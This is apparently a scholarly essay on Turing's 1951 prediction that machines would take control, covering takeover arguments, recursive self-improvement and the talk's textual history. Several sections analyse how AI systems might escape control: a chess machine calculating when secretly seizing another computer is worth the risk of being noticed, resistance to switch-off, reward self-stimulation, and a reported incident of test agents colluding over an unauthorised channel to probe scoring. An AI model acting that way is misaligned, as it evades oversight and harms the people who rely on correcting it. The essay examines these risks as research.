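Turing gives no rate of improvement. "Not take long" counts from the start of machine thinking, which he does not date in the talk. Elsewhere he put it a long way off. In the May 1951 broadcast he said the danger of machines superseding us, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium. In the January 1952 discussion, Max Newman supposed it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance in the imitation game with no questions barred. Turing agreed, and said at least a hundred years.

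Turing also gives the machines no motive or means for taking control. Earlier in the talk he remarks that the machine has no hands or feet, does not need to eat and has no desire to smoke, and will therefore spend most of its time playing games. It can only type, and he does not explain how it would come to control anything. The ending may be partly satire, as Gonçalves believes, but the argument is still worth testing because other people have since made it in earnest.

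### How the machines would pull ahead

Turing's best evidence that a machine could think was the brain. In the January 1952 discussion, Newman complained that too much of the argument was about hypothetical machines. He said he could write a routine in an hour or two to analyse every possible variation of chess, but it would take thousands of millions of years to run. He thought it most unlikely that engineers could ever make computers more than a thousand or two times faster. (They have gone far beyond that, and chess is still much too big to analyse completely.) Turing replied that time was the one real technical difficulty, but that it might be smaller than it looked, because brains think within a reasonable time.

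This is a good reply to Newman, but the brain is evidence only that something can think as well as a brain, and Turing needs machines that think better. We can expect them because builders of machines face fewer restrictions. Geoffrey Jefferson estimated that it would take 20,000 or more Manchester computers to match the number of nerve cells in a brain. The skull limits the size of a brain, but more computers can always be added. Jefferson also said that electricity travels along wires two or three million times faster than impulses travel along nerves. Even a machine that thought no better than a good mathematician, but a thousand times as fast, would do a week of the mathematician's unbroken thinking in about ten minutes.

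A machine that does not die has an advantage because learning takes time, and much of what a person has learnt is lost when he dies. Suppose a person needs twenty years of education and then works for forty. In 120 years, two people in succession do eighty years' work, and neither has more than forty years' experience. A machine that needs the same twenty years of education does a hundred years' work in that time and ends with a hundred years' experience. The machine in the talk keeps a permanent record of what has happened to it, so it could make good use of a long life.

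But humanity does not die either. Because Newton wrote down his discoveries, students learn in a term what took him years. So the machine has a great advantage over any one person and a smaller one over people as a whole. It keeps that smaller advantage because it can pass on knowledge that people cannot put into words. A chess master can leave his pupils his books but not his judgement, whereas an engineer who copies a machine's store also copies whatever judgement it has.

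Turing also exaggerates a little when he says there would be no question of the machines dying. Newman told Jefferson that a machine could keep information for at least a man's lifetime if someone refreshed it occasionally. In the talk, a mechanic keeps the machine in running order. If he thinks something has gone wrong, he can reset the machine to an earlier state, and the schoolmaster then has to teach it the later lessons again. The mechanic must therefore have some way of preserving earlier states, which is a good protection against death but also lets a person erase everything the machine has learnt since the state he restores.

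Conversation would let the machines pool what they had learnt separately. The Go-playing machine of the earlier example needed about 25 instances of a blunder to be fairly confident that it was a blunder. Twenty-five machines that compared records would need only one instance each. The machines could also improve by playing each other. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by playing itself and then beat one of the strongest existing chess programs.

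However, machines taught the same lessons by the same schoolmaster would have little to tell each other, unless their random tapes had made them develop differently. Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because the rules determine who has won, so two machines can find out which of them has the better idea without outside help. If they disagreed about whether a drug works, they could not settle it by discussion alone, because someone would have to give the drug to patients.

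### Would it take long?

Machines that improved steadily would eventually overtake people, but for this to happen quickly, improvement would probably have to speed up. In the January 1952 discussion, Turing hoped for "a sort of snowball effect". The more a machine had learnt, the more easily it ought to learn the next thing, because it would also be learning how to learn. His own experiments had not got that far, and he said his machine had learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. When Jefferson asked whether Turing or the machine was learning, Turing said he supposed both were.

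Many modern versions of the takeover argument rely on the idea that machines would design better machines. Turing does not say this in the talk. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with him at Bletchley Park, made that argument in 1965. Researchers now speak of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two researchers complain that people define the term in very different ways.

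Whether the snowball grows depends on the strength of the feedback. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure this strength with elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by one per cent. They show that net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop.

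In an invented example, machines become 10 per cent more capable, which raises research output by 5 per cent, and the extra research makes the machines another 4 per cent more capable. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4. The next two rounds therefore add 1.6 and 0.64 per cent, and the total gain never reaches 17 per cent. If the product were 1.2, successive rounds would add 10, 12 and 14.4 per cent, and the improvement would sustain itself.

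Discoveries also tend to become harder to make once researchers have made the easy ones. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive only if the feedback loops together overcome these diminishing returns. They include an economic loop as well as a technological one, since higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors produce a singularity, a point at which growth in the model becomes infinite, within six years. But the simulation starts when software research already needs no people, which is a later stage than the one where Turing's account begins.

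An AI researcher predicts in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that progress will look more linear than exponential. Models will become central to AI development, but friction will keep the process from feeding itself, and more of the work will be lost or repeated as people devote more computing power and agents to a problem. If this is right, Turing was wrong that machines would not take long to overtake people. He could still be right that they would do so at some stage, because a machine that improves at a constant rate will eventually overtake people who hardly improve at all. People would have more time to decide what to do about it.

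### Being cleverer and being in charge

Even if machines surpassed people in every intellectual subject, that alone would not put them in control. Turing does not define "take control", but a reasonable definition is that the machines' choices settle matters people care about, and people can no longer overrule them. A machine could be the best mathematician in the world and still settle only mathematical questions.

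Among people, intelligence and power are only loosely connected. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park were surely better at reasoning than many of the officers who acted on their results, but the officers commanded the ships because they had the rank and other people obeyed them. A clever person without rank has to persuade the people who give the orders.

A defender of Turing can reply that differences between people are too small to tell us much, and that the better comparison is between people and other animals. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide, because people are more intelligent. Turing seems to have had a similar comparison in mind in his May 1951 broadcast, when he mentioned the theoretical possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede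 us.

The comparison is a reason to worry, but people had hands, tools and large numbers as well as intelligence. People also build and test the machines and control their electricity supply, whereas gorillas had no such control over people. Turing's machines would start with none of people's advantages except language, while people would already have all of them.

Language alone might be enough for machines to begin gaining control. A machine that only types can still give advice, and people will take that advice if it is usually better than anyone else's. They can also give the machine hands, as Turing had expected in 1947. In both cases machines gain influence because people find them useful, which is close to what Butler described.

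### What *Erewhon* adds

In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country whose people long ago destroyed their machines, and translates the book that persuaded them to do it, *The Book of the Machines*. Its imaginary author fears how fast machines are developing and how people come to depend on them, though he fears none of the existing machines. Butler recalls in a preface to *Erewhon* that the first part he wrote was "Darwin among the Machines", an article printed in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863. In the extract in *Related to Speculation regarding the future evolution of mind (c.1850-1940)*, an Oxford web page, he writes that people are becoming more subservient to machines "day by day", as more of them spend their lives tending machinery. There is no revolt in this story, and when Turing says that the machines would take control "in the way" Butler mentions,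 he seems to mean gradual dependence.

Other details in Butler match the talk closely. His imaginary author notes that when one engine whistles to another, the second can respond only because its driver hears the whistle. He foresees machines that will hear for themselves and have a language as intricate as ours. He considers whether people might keep up, with children learning differential calculus from their mothers and nurses as they now learn to speak, but thinks it improbable. Turing also gives the intellectuals the task of keeping up with the machines, and in the same sentence calls their powers feeble.

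A railway timetable can illustrate how dependence on a machine might become control. Newman mentioned in the January 1952 discussion that a computer could look up a train in a timetable. Suppose a railway goes further and lets a machine write the timetable. In the first year a clerk checks every line. By the twentieth year the clerks have retired, and the trains run two minutes apart in a pattern that nobody could work out by hand. Turning the machine off would stop the trains, so the managers can no longer refuse its timetables, even though it has done nothing except its job.

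They can still replace the machine, or tell it to favour cheap trains over fast ones. They can also see whether the trains are late, even if they cannot follow the machine's reasoning. If the machine were advising them on how to avoid a war or a depression, they would be much worse off. They could not judge that advice by its results, which come late and have many causes, so the machine's superior intelligence would matter more.

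Another Erewhonian in Butler's novel takes the opposite view, that machines are extra limbs people have made for themselves. A gardener may need his spade, but it does not control him. This is a fair answer for spades, and perhaps for timetables, but it is less convincing for a machine that chooses what to do next on grounds its owner does not understand.

### Handing over power to keep up

People might also hand over control because they are competing. Suppose two shipping firms each make £5 million a year under human managers. If one lets a faster and cheaper machine make its decisions, it makes £8 million and its rival makes £1 million. If both do so, they undercut each other and make £4 million each. Whatever its rival does, each firm earns more by handing over its decisions, so both do it and both earn less than before. The same could happen between armies, if an officer who stops to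 think about a machine's recommendation loses to one who does not.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition of this kind would favour machines that are good at gaining influence. His argument has the advantage that nobody has to want this outcome, but it does require the machines to make better decisions than people. Otherwise, the firms that kept their managers would win. Governments can also change the incentives. They already stop firms from saving money by leaving lifeboats off ships, and they could require a person to approve certain decisions. This would be harder if governments were competing too, since a country that forbade its own firms or armies to use the machines might fear losing to one that did not.

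### Machines with something to gain

AI researchers most often discuss a version of the takeover argument about machines that pursue goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the example of a robot designed to play chess, much as Turing's machine would have been. He argued that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It could do all this without any hostility to people, because a robot that is off cannot win at chess and one with more computing power wins more often.

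The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that a machine of any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, so we cannot rely on clever machines to be wise or kind. He also argued that machines with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same things, including their own survival and more resources. This second claim gives machines a reason to take control, which Turing leaves out, and Turing's claim that machines would outstrip us partly explains how they could.

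A goal that is harmless in a weak machine can become dangerous as the machine gets more intelligent. Suppose a chess machine has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and could raise this to 95 per cent by secretly taking over a second computer. If there is a one in ten chance that its owner will notice and switch it off, taking over the computer lowers its overall chance of winning to 85.5 per cent. The takeover improves its chances only if the risk of being switched off is below about 5 per cent. A more intelligent machine would presumably be better at escaping notice, which could bring the risk below that level.

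The argument depends on the assumption that the machines will plan in this way. The machine in the talk chooses by precedent and does not look ahead, so it would not seize a second computer unless it had done something similar before with a good outcome. But Turing expected its methods to become highly sophisticated, and people have since built programs that do plan. His machine would also gain from getting hold of the keyboard, because it learns to seek a pleasure signal that the schoolmaster sends, and it could then send itself that signal constantly.

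Russell accepts much of this reasoning. A robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. He therefore proposes building machines that are unsure what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. This solves the problem of Omohundro's robot only if engineers can build such machines and keep them uncertain, but it does mean that a very intelligent machine need not seek power.

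### Do machines need appetites?

A common objection is that machines have no desires and so no reason to take control. In the January 1952 discussion, Jefferson said that machines know nothing of hunger, fatigue or sexual urges, and perform their tasks with "an absence of distracting thoughts which is quite inhuman". He was arguing that machines do not think as people do, and nobody there raised the question of control. But his remarks can easily be adapted to support the objection, since an ambition to rule looks like another human distraction.

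Richard Braithwaite, another of the speakers, gave a reason to doubt that the machines Turing wanted could do without desires. A simple feedback device, he said, can adjust a machine to one feature of its surroundings. People and animals can adjust to almost any feature because they attend to what interests them, and their interests come largely from their appetites, drives and instincts. He concluded that a machine would need something corresponding to appetites to learn from experience in general. It might even need an emotional apparatus that switched it to a different way of working when its surroundings became too unsatisfactory.

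If Braithwaite was right, the objection fails for the machines Turing's argument is about, because any machine able to overtake people at everything would have appetites. When Newman reminded him of what he had said about appetites, Braithwaite stood by it but replied that the problems raised by a machine's having them were "not properly our concern today". Turing said only that he did not envisage teaching the machine to throw temperamental scenes. He thought some such effects were likely to occur as a by-product of genuine teaching, and that the teachers would be more interested in curbing them than in encouraging them. He seems to have assumed that the teachers would be able to curb them.

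Braithwaite may well have been wrong. Language models have gained an enormous range of knowledge by learning to predict text, which is hard to call an appetite. They have also had some training with rewards, but a reward signal that adjusts a program's numbers is not obviously a desire. The objection is still weaker than it looks, because neither of the other ways of reaching Turing's conclusion requires the machines to want anything. The railway's machine could leave its managers helpless without caring about trains, and the shipping firms would give up their decisions because of what their owners wanted.

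### Switching them off

People who build a machine can presumably turn it off, as Turing had imagined them doing in the May 1951 broadcast.

Turing's nephew does not think switching the machine off would work. In Information Age's *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*, he argues that computers now belong to networks with plenty of spare capacity, so a machine able to communicate with others and spread around the world could not be unplugged. He says it would have "escaped in the instant that it is invented". This goes too far, because a new machine starts on particular computers and needs time and access to others before it can spread. An attentive owner has a chance to stop it during that period. The nephew is more convincing about what happens after it spreads, when switching off one computer would achieve nothing.

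A machine might also have good reason to leave the switch alone. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60 per cent chance of benefiting its owner by 10 units and a 40 per cent chance of harming him by 10. If it goes ahead without asking, his expected benefit is 2. If it asks first, and he allows only the good actions, his expected benefit is 6. A robot that cares only about its owner's interests therefore does better to let him decide.

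The result depends on the owner's judgement. If he is wrong 20 per cent of the time, asking is worth 4, which is still better than going ahead. If he is wrong 40 per cent of the time, asking is worth only 2, the same as going ahead. If he is wrong more often than that, the robot would serve him better by ignoring him. So the arrangement is least secure in the situation Turing predicted, where machines are much better judges than we are.

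The railway example suggests a more ordinary difficulty. Its managers can reach the switch at any time, and the machine will not stop them, but they will not use it because the trains would stop. An off switch protects people only while they can do without the machine, and Butler's imaginary author gave this as a reason for acting early. He wanted his readers to restrain the machines while they still could, and to destroy the more advanced ones, though he admitted these were harmless in themselves.

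### The premises in late 2026

Some recent measurements bear on Turing's claim that the machines would soon outstrip us. METR estimates the length of tasks that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Cunningham and colleagues estimate,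 in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also warn that AI systems could improve at AI research benchmarks without improving at broader economically valuable tasks, whereas Turing's prediction was about our powers in general.

His other claims are easier to check. A company can keep a copy of a model for as long as it likes, so models do not die unless people delete them, though companies do stop running old models when they have better ones. Machines also converse with each other, sometimes when they should not. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of an incident in July. Many of OpenAI's agents, which should have been working in isolation during a test, exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and hundreds of them joined in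 an attack on another company, Hugging Face. According to METR, they seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, which is a much smaller ambition than taking control, though they pursued it together without being told to.

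## Publication after Turing's death and later readings

Turing never published the talk. His mother, Sara Turing, included it in her 1959 biography of him, five years after his death. That book later became hard to find, and most people who quote the talk now use a version published in 2004. The printed versions are nearly identical but differ at one point in the final paragraph, and the typed copies at King's College, Cambridge help explain why.

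### The typescripts at King's College

King's College, Cambridge, has three versions of Turing's text. Two share an envelope with the reference AMT/B/4. One of these has pages numbered 1 to 10, and the other is a carbon copy with pages numbered 96 to 101. The third, AMT/B/20, fills six sheets in its own folder.

The talk has roughly 1,900 words, which comes to about 190 words a page in the ten-page copy and about 320 in the carbon. The carbon's figure is normal for double spacing. A typist may have spaced the ten-page copy widely so that Turing could read aloud from it or write corrections between the lines.

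The carbon's six pages are numbered 96 to 101, so the typist, or someone later, must have made it part of a set of papers at least 101 pages long. Something similar happened to Turing's 1950 *Mind* paper. King's has a typed copy of it in a ring binder that belonged to Sara Turing, with a title in her handwriting. Its pages have two sets of numbers, 2 to 40 and 146 to 184. Each set covers 39 pages, so somebody probably renumbered a finished typescript to fit a longer sequence.

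If the talk and the *Mind* paper belonged to the same page sequence, 44 pages came between them, more than enough for the texts of the May 1951 broadcast and the January 1952 discussion. Together, the four texts would have made a sensible collection of Turing's writings on machine intelligence, but the page numbers are the only evidence for such a collection.

Sara Turing is the likeliest person to have put one together. The *Supplementary catalogue of papers and correspondence of Alan Mathison Turing* (Alton and Harper, 1985) lists the letters people sent her in 1957–58 while she was preparing the biography, and correspondence from 1971–72 about a proposed *Collected Works*. She would have needed typed copies for either project, but the *Collected Works* fits the page numbering better. In the biography the talk begins on page 128 and takes up about as many pages as it does in the carbon,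 so a typescript of the whole book would probably have reached it well after page 96, though an early draft could have been shorter.

The *Mind* typescript may be older than either project. It includes an extra footnote with a handwritten note, which Alton and Harper attribute to Turing, though a later cataloguer added a question mark. If Turing wrote the note, the typescript existed before he died in June 1954, and only the second set of page numbers could be his mother's work.

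AMT/B/20 may be the top copy typed with the carbon copy of pages 96 to 101. It has the right number of sheets, and if its page numbers also match, it is almost certainly the top copy.

AMT/B/4 and AMT/B/20 could easily have become separated. According to The National Archives' *The Papers of Alan Mathison Turing*, the A. M. Turing Trust, founded in 1975, assembled the group of papers that includes AMT/B/4. AMT/B/20 belongs to a miscellaneous group that King's collected between 1984 and 1996, some of it from the college's own administration.

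There was also at least one earlier typescript. Copeland based his edition on a copy in AMT/B/4 marked "Typist's Typescript". In its last paragraph he found a handwritten phrase with the marginal note "Inserted from Turing's Typescript". So Turing typed the talk himself, a typist copied it, and someone later compared the two and restored some missing words. That person was probably not Turing, who is unlikely to have referred to himself by his surname. It may not have been his mother either, since she wrote "Alan" when labelling a childhood drawing. One of the colleagues who sorted his papers seems more likely.

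Turing's own typescript is probably lost. If it were the other copy in the envelope, Copeland would surely have printed it instead of relying on a note in the margin. It could conceivably be AMT/B/20. If so, the restored phrase should appear there in type.

### The printed editions

Sara Turing's biography of her son, *Alan M. Turing* (Cambridge: Heffer, 1959), has two parts, one "mainly biographical" and the other about his work on computing and biological growth. The talk must have appeared in the second part, probably in the chapter on computing. In the 2012 reissue, that chapter, *Computing Machinery*, opens with a long quotation from the mathematician John von Neumann about Turing's theoretical machines of 1936.

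The logician Martin Davis, in his foreword to the reissue, describes Sara Turing as a woman in her seventies mourning a son she had in many ways failed to understand. She compiled the book from his school reports, copies of his publications and experts' comments on his achievements. This may explain why she printed in full a talk that he had left unpublished. Copeland regrets that she introduced some errors into the text, but he does not list them.

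In 1996 the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed Turing's text on pages 256 to 260. The editors introduced it as a posthumous essay and used it to begin an occasional series of documents, usually translations, that were "otherwise not readily available". The talk was an odd choice for this series, since it was in English and had been published 37 years earlier in the biography. The editors must have thought that few of their readers could get the biography, which Cambridge University Press described in 2012 as unavailable for many years. Their remark also suggests that the volumes of Turing's *Collected Works* that Elsevier published in 1992 left the talk out.

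Copeland was working on his own edition soon afterwards, and the Archive Centre at King's has his typescript of it from 1997–98. He published it in 1999 in *Machine Intelligence 15*, which Turing's wartime colleague Donald Michie helped to edit, and again in 2004 in *The Essential Turing*. Only the 2004 book reached a wide readership. Copeland says it would not have existed without the support of P. N. Furbank, Turing's friend and literary executor.

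### Where the texts differ

The restored phrase is in the passage about intellectuals who fear for their jobs. In the 2004 edition, Turing says they will have plenty to do "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say", i.e. trying to keep their intelligence up to the machines' standard. The 1996 printing lacks the words about understanding the machines.

The typist almost certainly left the phrase out by accident. Turing uses "trying" three times close together, and a copyist whose eye jumps from one use of a word to the next will omit the words between them. If we remove the phrase from Copeland's text, Turing tells the intellectuals that there would be plenty to do, "i.e. in trying to keep" up, and the "i.e." has nothing to explain. If Turing had cut the phrase himself, he would presumably have deleted the "i.e." too. The stray "i.e." may also have alerted the person who went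 back to compare the copies.

Without the phrase, the intellectuals are in a race with the machines that they will probably lose. The phrase makes keeping up mainly a matter of understanding, which is easier, since a student can follow a proof that he could never have found. Turing also says that the machines would be *trying* to say something. They might themselves struggle to put some of what they know into words people would follow.

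The longer version makes the intellectuals' future slightly more hopeful and more comical, because they would still have work puzzling over somebody else's remarks. This matters for the argument about whether Turing was joking, and a reader of the 1996 text would miss it. Gonçalves, who thinks that the intellectuals are the target of the joke, quotes the longer version without Copeland's brackets, so his readers cannot tell that the versions differ.

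Copeland's edition differs from the typescript in one other place, where the typescript may be better. Turing is explaining that a learning machine can make progress even if it weighs its precedents crudely. The typescript has "the crudeness of the choice rules", which Copeland changes to "the choice [of] rules". The original makes good sense, because Turing has just described a rule for making choices, which is to take the action with the most votes in its favour. With Copeland's addition, the crudeness is in how someone picks the rules, which Turing had not been discussing at that point.

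### Who could have read the talk

Until 1959, only people who had heard the talk or seen a typescript could have known what Turing said in it. Researchers who started work on machine intelligence in the 1950s had his *Mind* paper and, if they had listened to British radio, his broadcasts. After 1959, readers could find the talk in his mother's biography of him, but they had to look for it after her account of his schooldays.

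Some readers of the biography were well able to appreciate the talk. Alton and Harper list letters to Sara Turing from readers of the book, and her correspondents included the American logician Theodore Hailperin and the French mathematician René Thom. Their names alone do not show that they noticed the talk.

The most interesting possible reader is I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that machines would design better machines. Alton and Harper also list correspondence between Good and Sara Turing, so he very likely knew of her book. But he did not need it to learn what Turing thought, because he had worked with Turing during the war and exchanged letters with him in 1948 about chess-playing machines and the number of neurons in the brain. If Turing influenced Good on this subject, it was probably through conversation.

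More than a decade before Good's article, Turing predicted that machines would take control, but there is no evidence that his talk shaped the early discussion. His indexes of experiences were also an early idea, again with no evidence of influence.

The talk is now easy to find online. On his website, *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges describes it as a 1951 lecture separate from the broadcasts and directs readers to the typescripts at King's, which has put its Turing papers online. Other websites also host the text, including Gwern.net, which has the chapter from *The Essential Turing*. On Fermat's Library, where readers annotate scientific papers, one annotator of the 1996 version finds "great insights" in the last paragraph.

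That closing paragraph now attracts most of the attention because it is easy to quote on its own. In the rest of the talk, Turing argues about Gödel's theorem and describes a design for a learning machine. Readers who see only the quotation may miss the sentence in which he asks his listeners to assume "for the sake of argument" that intelligent machines are possible.

### "Comic-strip stuff" and gentle mockery

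Copeland gives the talk's ending one short paragraph in an introduction of about six pages. He calls Turing's vision of the future "now hackneyed" and adds, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." Gonçalves thinks that this treats Turing's remarks as childish comedy, but he leaves out Copeland's next sentence, which says that the images nevertheless reveal Turing's profound grasp of what a universal machine could do, at a time when the only computers were minuscule. The word "now" also implies that the vision became hackneyed only after other people had copied it or thought of it for themselves.

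Copeland admires the insight behind the ending but does not treat the ending as an argument. He quotes two phrases from it, does not discuss Turing's reasons, and says there is "more of the same" in the May 1951 broadcast. This blurs a difference between the two talks, because in the broadcast Turing allows that people might keep the machines subservient. Calling the ending comic-strip stuff also reflects how it looked in 2004 and is not evidence of how Turing meant it.

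In a 2015 passage that Gonçalves quotes, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot wrote that Turing followed Butler in making fun of the fear that machines would get out of control. She called his response "gentle mockery" with "a serious edge". Turing, she wrote, said that we should feel greatly humbled as a species if runaway AI came, and he seemed almost to welcome the lesson.

There is good evidence for the mockery. Turing tells the intellectuals that they are probably mistaken to worry, then gives a reason that would worry most of them more. He also describes a machine that has no desire to smoke and passes its time playing bridge. According to *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*, Sara Turing's non-expert friends thought the speakers in the January 1952 discussion presented the subject "most amusingly". Copeland himself, in a later biography, chose "humour" as the first of three words to sum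 Turing up.

However, Proudfoot's evidence for the serious edge comes from the May 1951 broadcast, and she has slightly altered its meaning. Turing said that we should feel greatly humbled *even if* we could keep the machines in a subservient position. He thought that being less intelligent than something else would humble us whether or not it ruled us, so he was not describing runaway machines. The only fear he mentions in the talk is the intellectuals' fear of losing their jobs.

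### Satire with intellectuals as its target

Gonçalves agrees that Turing was being ironic but thinks other scholars have missed the point of the irony. He defines satire as "irony with a point" and argues that Turing was satirizing chauvinists of all kinds, meaning people convinced of their own group's superiority. He says the main targets were intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power. He thinks Turing hoped machines would surpass such people and make them ordinary, as their work became "mechanical" too.

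Gonçalves begins with a letter that Geoffrey Jefferson sent to Sara Turing in December 1954, which describes her son as "a sort of scientific Shelley". Jefferson was thinking partly of Turing's unworldly manners. Gonçalves takes the comparison more seriously, because the poet Percy Bysshe Shelley was also a radical who imagined a freer society. He adds that irony has often allowed people to publish unwelcome ideas, and cites a study of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who used irony when his views on religion might have led to persecution.

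The people who knew Turing give this some support. Denis Williams, a mathematician and contemporary of Turing's at King's, recalled that Turing would work out fantastic schemes in mock-serious detail, such as one for faking prehistoric cave paintings. He wrote that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". His recollection appears in Sara Turing's biography, the book in which the talk was first printed.

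Turing's reference to *Erewhon* also fits. Sara Turing wrote that her son especially liked the novel in his late teens and that it may have set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. Furbank, Turing's literary executor, published a study of Butler in 1948, the year he and Turing met, so Turing had someone to discuss the book with. George Orwell had presented *Erewhon* as a satire on Victorian England in a BBC programme for schools in 1945.

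Turing's reference to Samuel Butler does not by itself make his prediction satirical. In a preface to *Erewhon*, Butler complained that reviewers had taken his chapters on machines as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd, which he denied intending. Gonçalves, like those reviewers, calls the chapters a satire of Darwin. If readers could mistake the purpose of Butler's irony while he was alive to correct them, we should be cautious about interpreting Turing's.

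The likely audience may be better evidence. Many members of the '51 Society were academics, so if Turing did address the club, he was making a pointed joke by telling a room of intellectuals that intellectuals would oppose his machines out of fear for their jobs. Gonçalves could have made more of this, but he follows Copeland in treating the talk as a broadcast, so he thinks of the national media instead.

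Gonçalves suggests that Turing "genuinely believed" the machines were possible and was not only joking, which seems right. But one piece of his evidence is weak. He quotes Turing's remark in the *Mind* paper that certain things are possibilities of the near future "rather than Utopian dreams", and connects it with a long list of abilities that includes falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. In the paper, the remark comes just after a much more modest claim, that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose better. Turing's forecast in the same paper of how computers would play the imitation game in about fifty years is better evidence that he believed the machines were possible.

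The hardest part of Gonçalves's argument to accept is his claim that the machines would spread power more evenly because individuals, rather than states or large corporations, would educate them. His evidence is Max Newman's recollection that Turing imagined proud owners telling each other, "My machine said such a funny thing this morning". In the talk, however, the machine has a schoolmaster and a mechanic but no owner, and at the end the machines take control. Intellectuals would lose power if that happened, but ordinary people would not gain it. Gonçalves can avoid this conclusion only by treating the talk's last sentence as ironic and the sentences before it as sincere. Turing joins them with "therefore", which suggests that he meant them in the same way.

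Gonçalves was less certain in his doctoral thesis (2020), where he wrote that people may see the future Turing prophesied "as a dystopia just as much as a utopia". This seems to describe the talk better than the utopian reading he argued for three years later. At the end of the later article, he also admits that the power of machine intelligence is becoming concentrated in a few hands, so if Turing did hope for the opposite, he has so far been wrong.

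### Frankenstein and the warning

Other writers have compared Turing with Victor Frankenstein, the scientist in Mary Shelley's novel who is horrified by the creature he brings to life. Wolfe Mays, a Manchester philosopher who attended the 1949 discussions there, complained in 1952 of the "Frankenstein nature of the machine-mind". Hodges wrote in his biography that there was a Shelley in Turing but also a Frankenstein, with "the proud irresponsibility of pure science".

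Gonçalves answers that Frankenstein abandoned his creature, whereas Turing wanted to educate his machines. He also points out that in the May 1951 broadcast Turing hoped nobody would put much effort into giving machines a human shape, because he thought the results would be as unpleasant as artificial flowers. Both points are fair, but the first is less reassuring than it sounds. The machines that take control in the talk have all been well educated, and Turing does not suggest that they would do so because of bad teaching.

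The computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote in 2007 that "Turing was his own Mary Shelley", meaning that Turing himself thought about where the work would lead and did not need a novelist to warn him. Writers on AI risk such as Stuart Russell hold a similar view, reading the talk's ending as a plain warning that machines more intelligent than people may escape human control.

The wording of the ending supports this view more than the scholars of Turing's humour allow. Turing hedges where a satirist would usually exaggerate, calling it "probable" that the intellectuals are mistaken and saying it "seems probable" that the machines would soon outstrip us. He also gives reasons for his prediction. He made related claims elsewhere without any obvious joke, as when he said in the May 1951 broadcast that the new danger "can give us anxiety". The nearest thing to a joke in the talk's last three sentences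 is "feeble powers", which could equally be a sober comparison.

The talk gives no sign that Turing wanted his listeners to do anything about machines taking control. A warning normally tells people that an outcome is bad or how they might avoid it, and Turing does neither here. The words "danger" and "anxiety" come from the broadcast, and readers who hear alarm in the talk may be carrying them over. In "we should have to expect the machines to take control", "have to" could express reluctance or mean only that the conclusion follows.

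Turing probably meant the prediction and enjoyed how it would sound to his audience. Russell's reading is right about the content, and Proudfoot and Gonçalves are right about the tone, but neither reading establishes that Turing would have welcomed the predicted outcome. His feelings about it are much harder to determine. He knew the story of Butler's novel well and mentions the book at the end of the talk, but he does not say whether he thought the Erewhonians were wise to destroy their machines.
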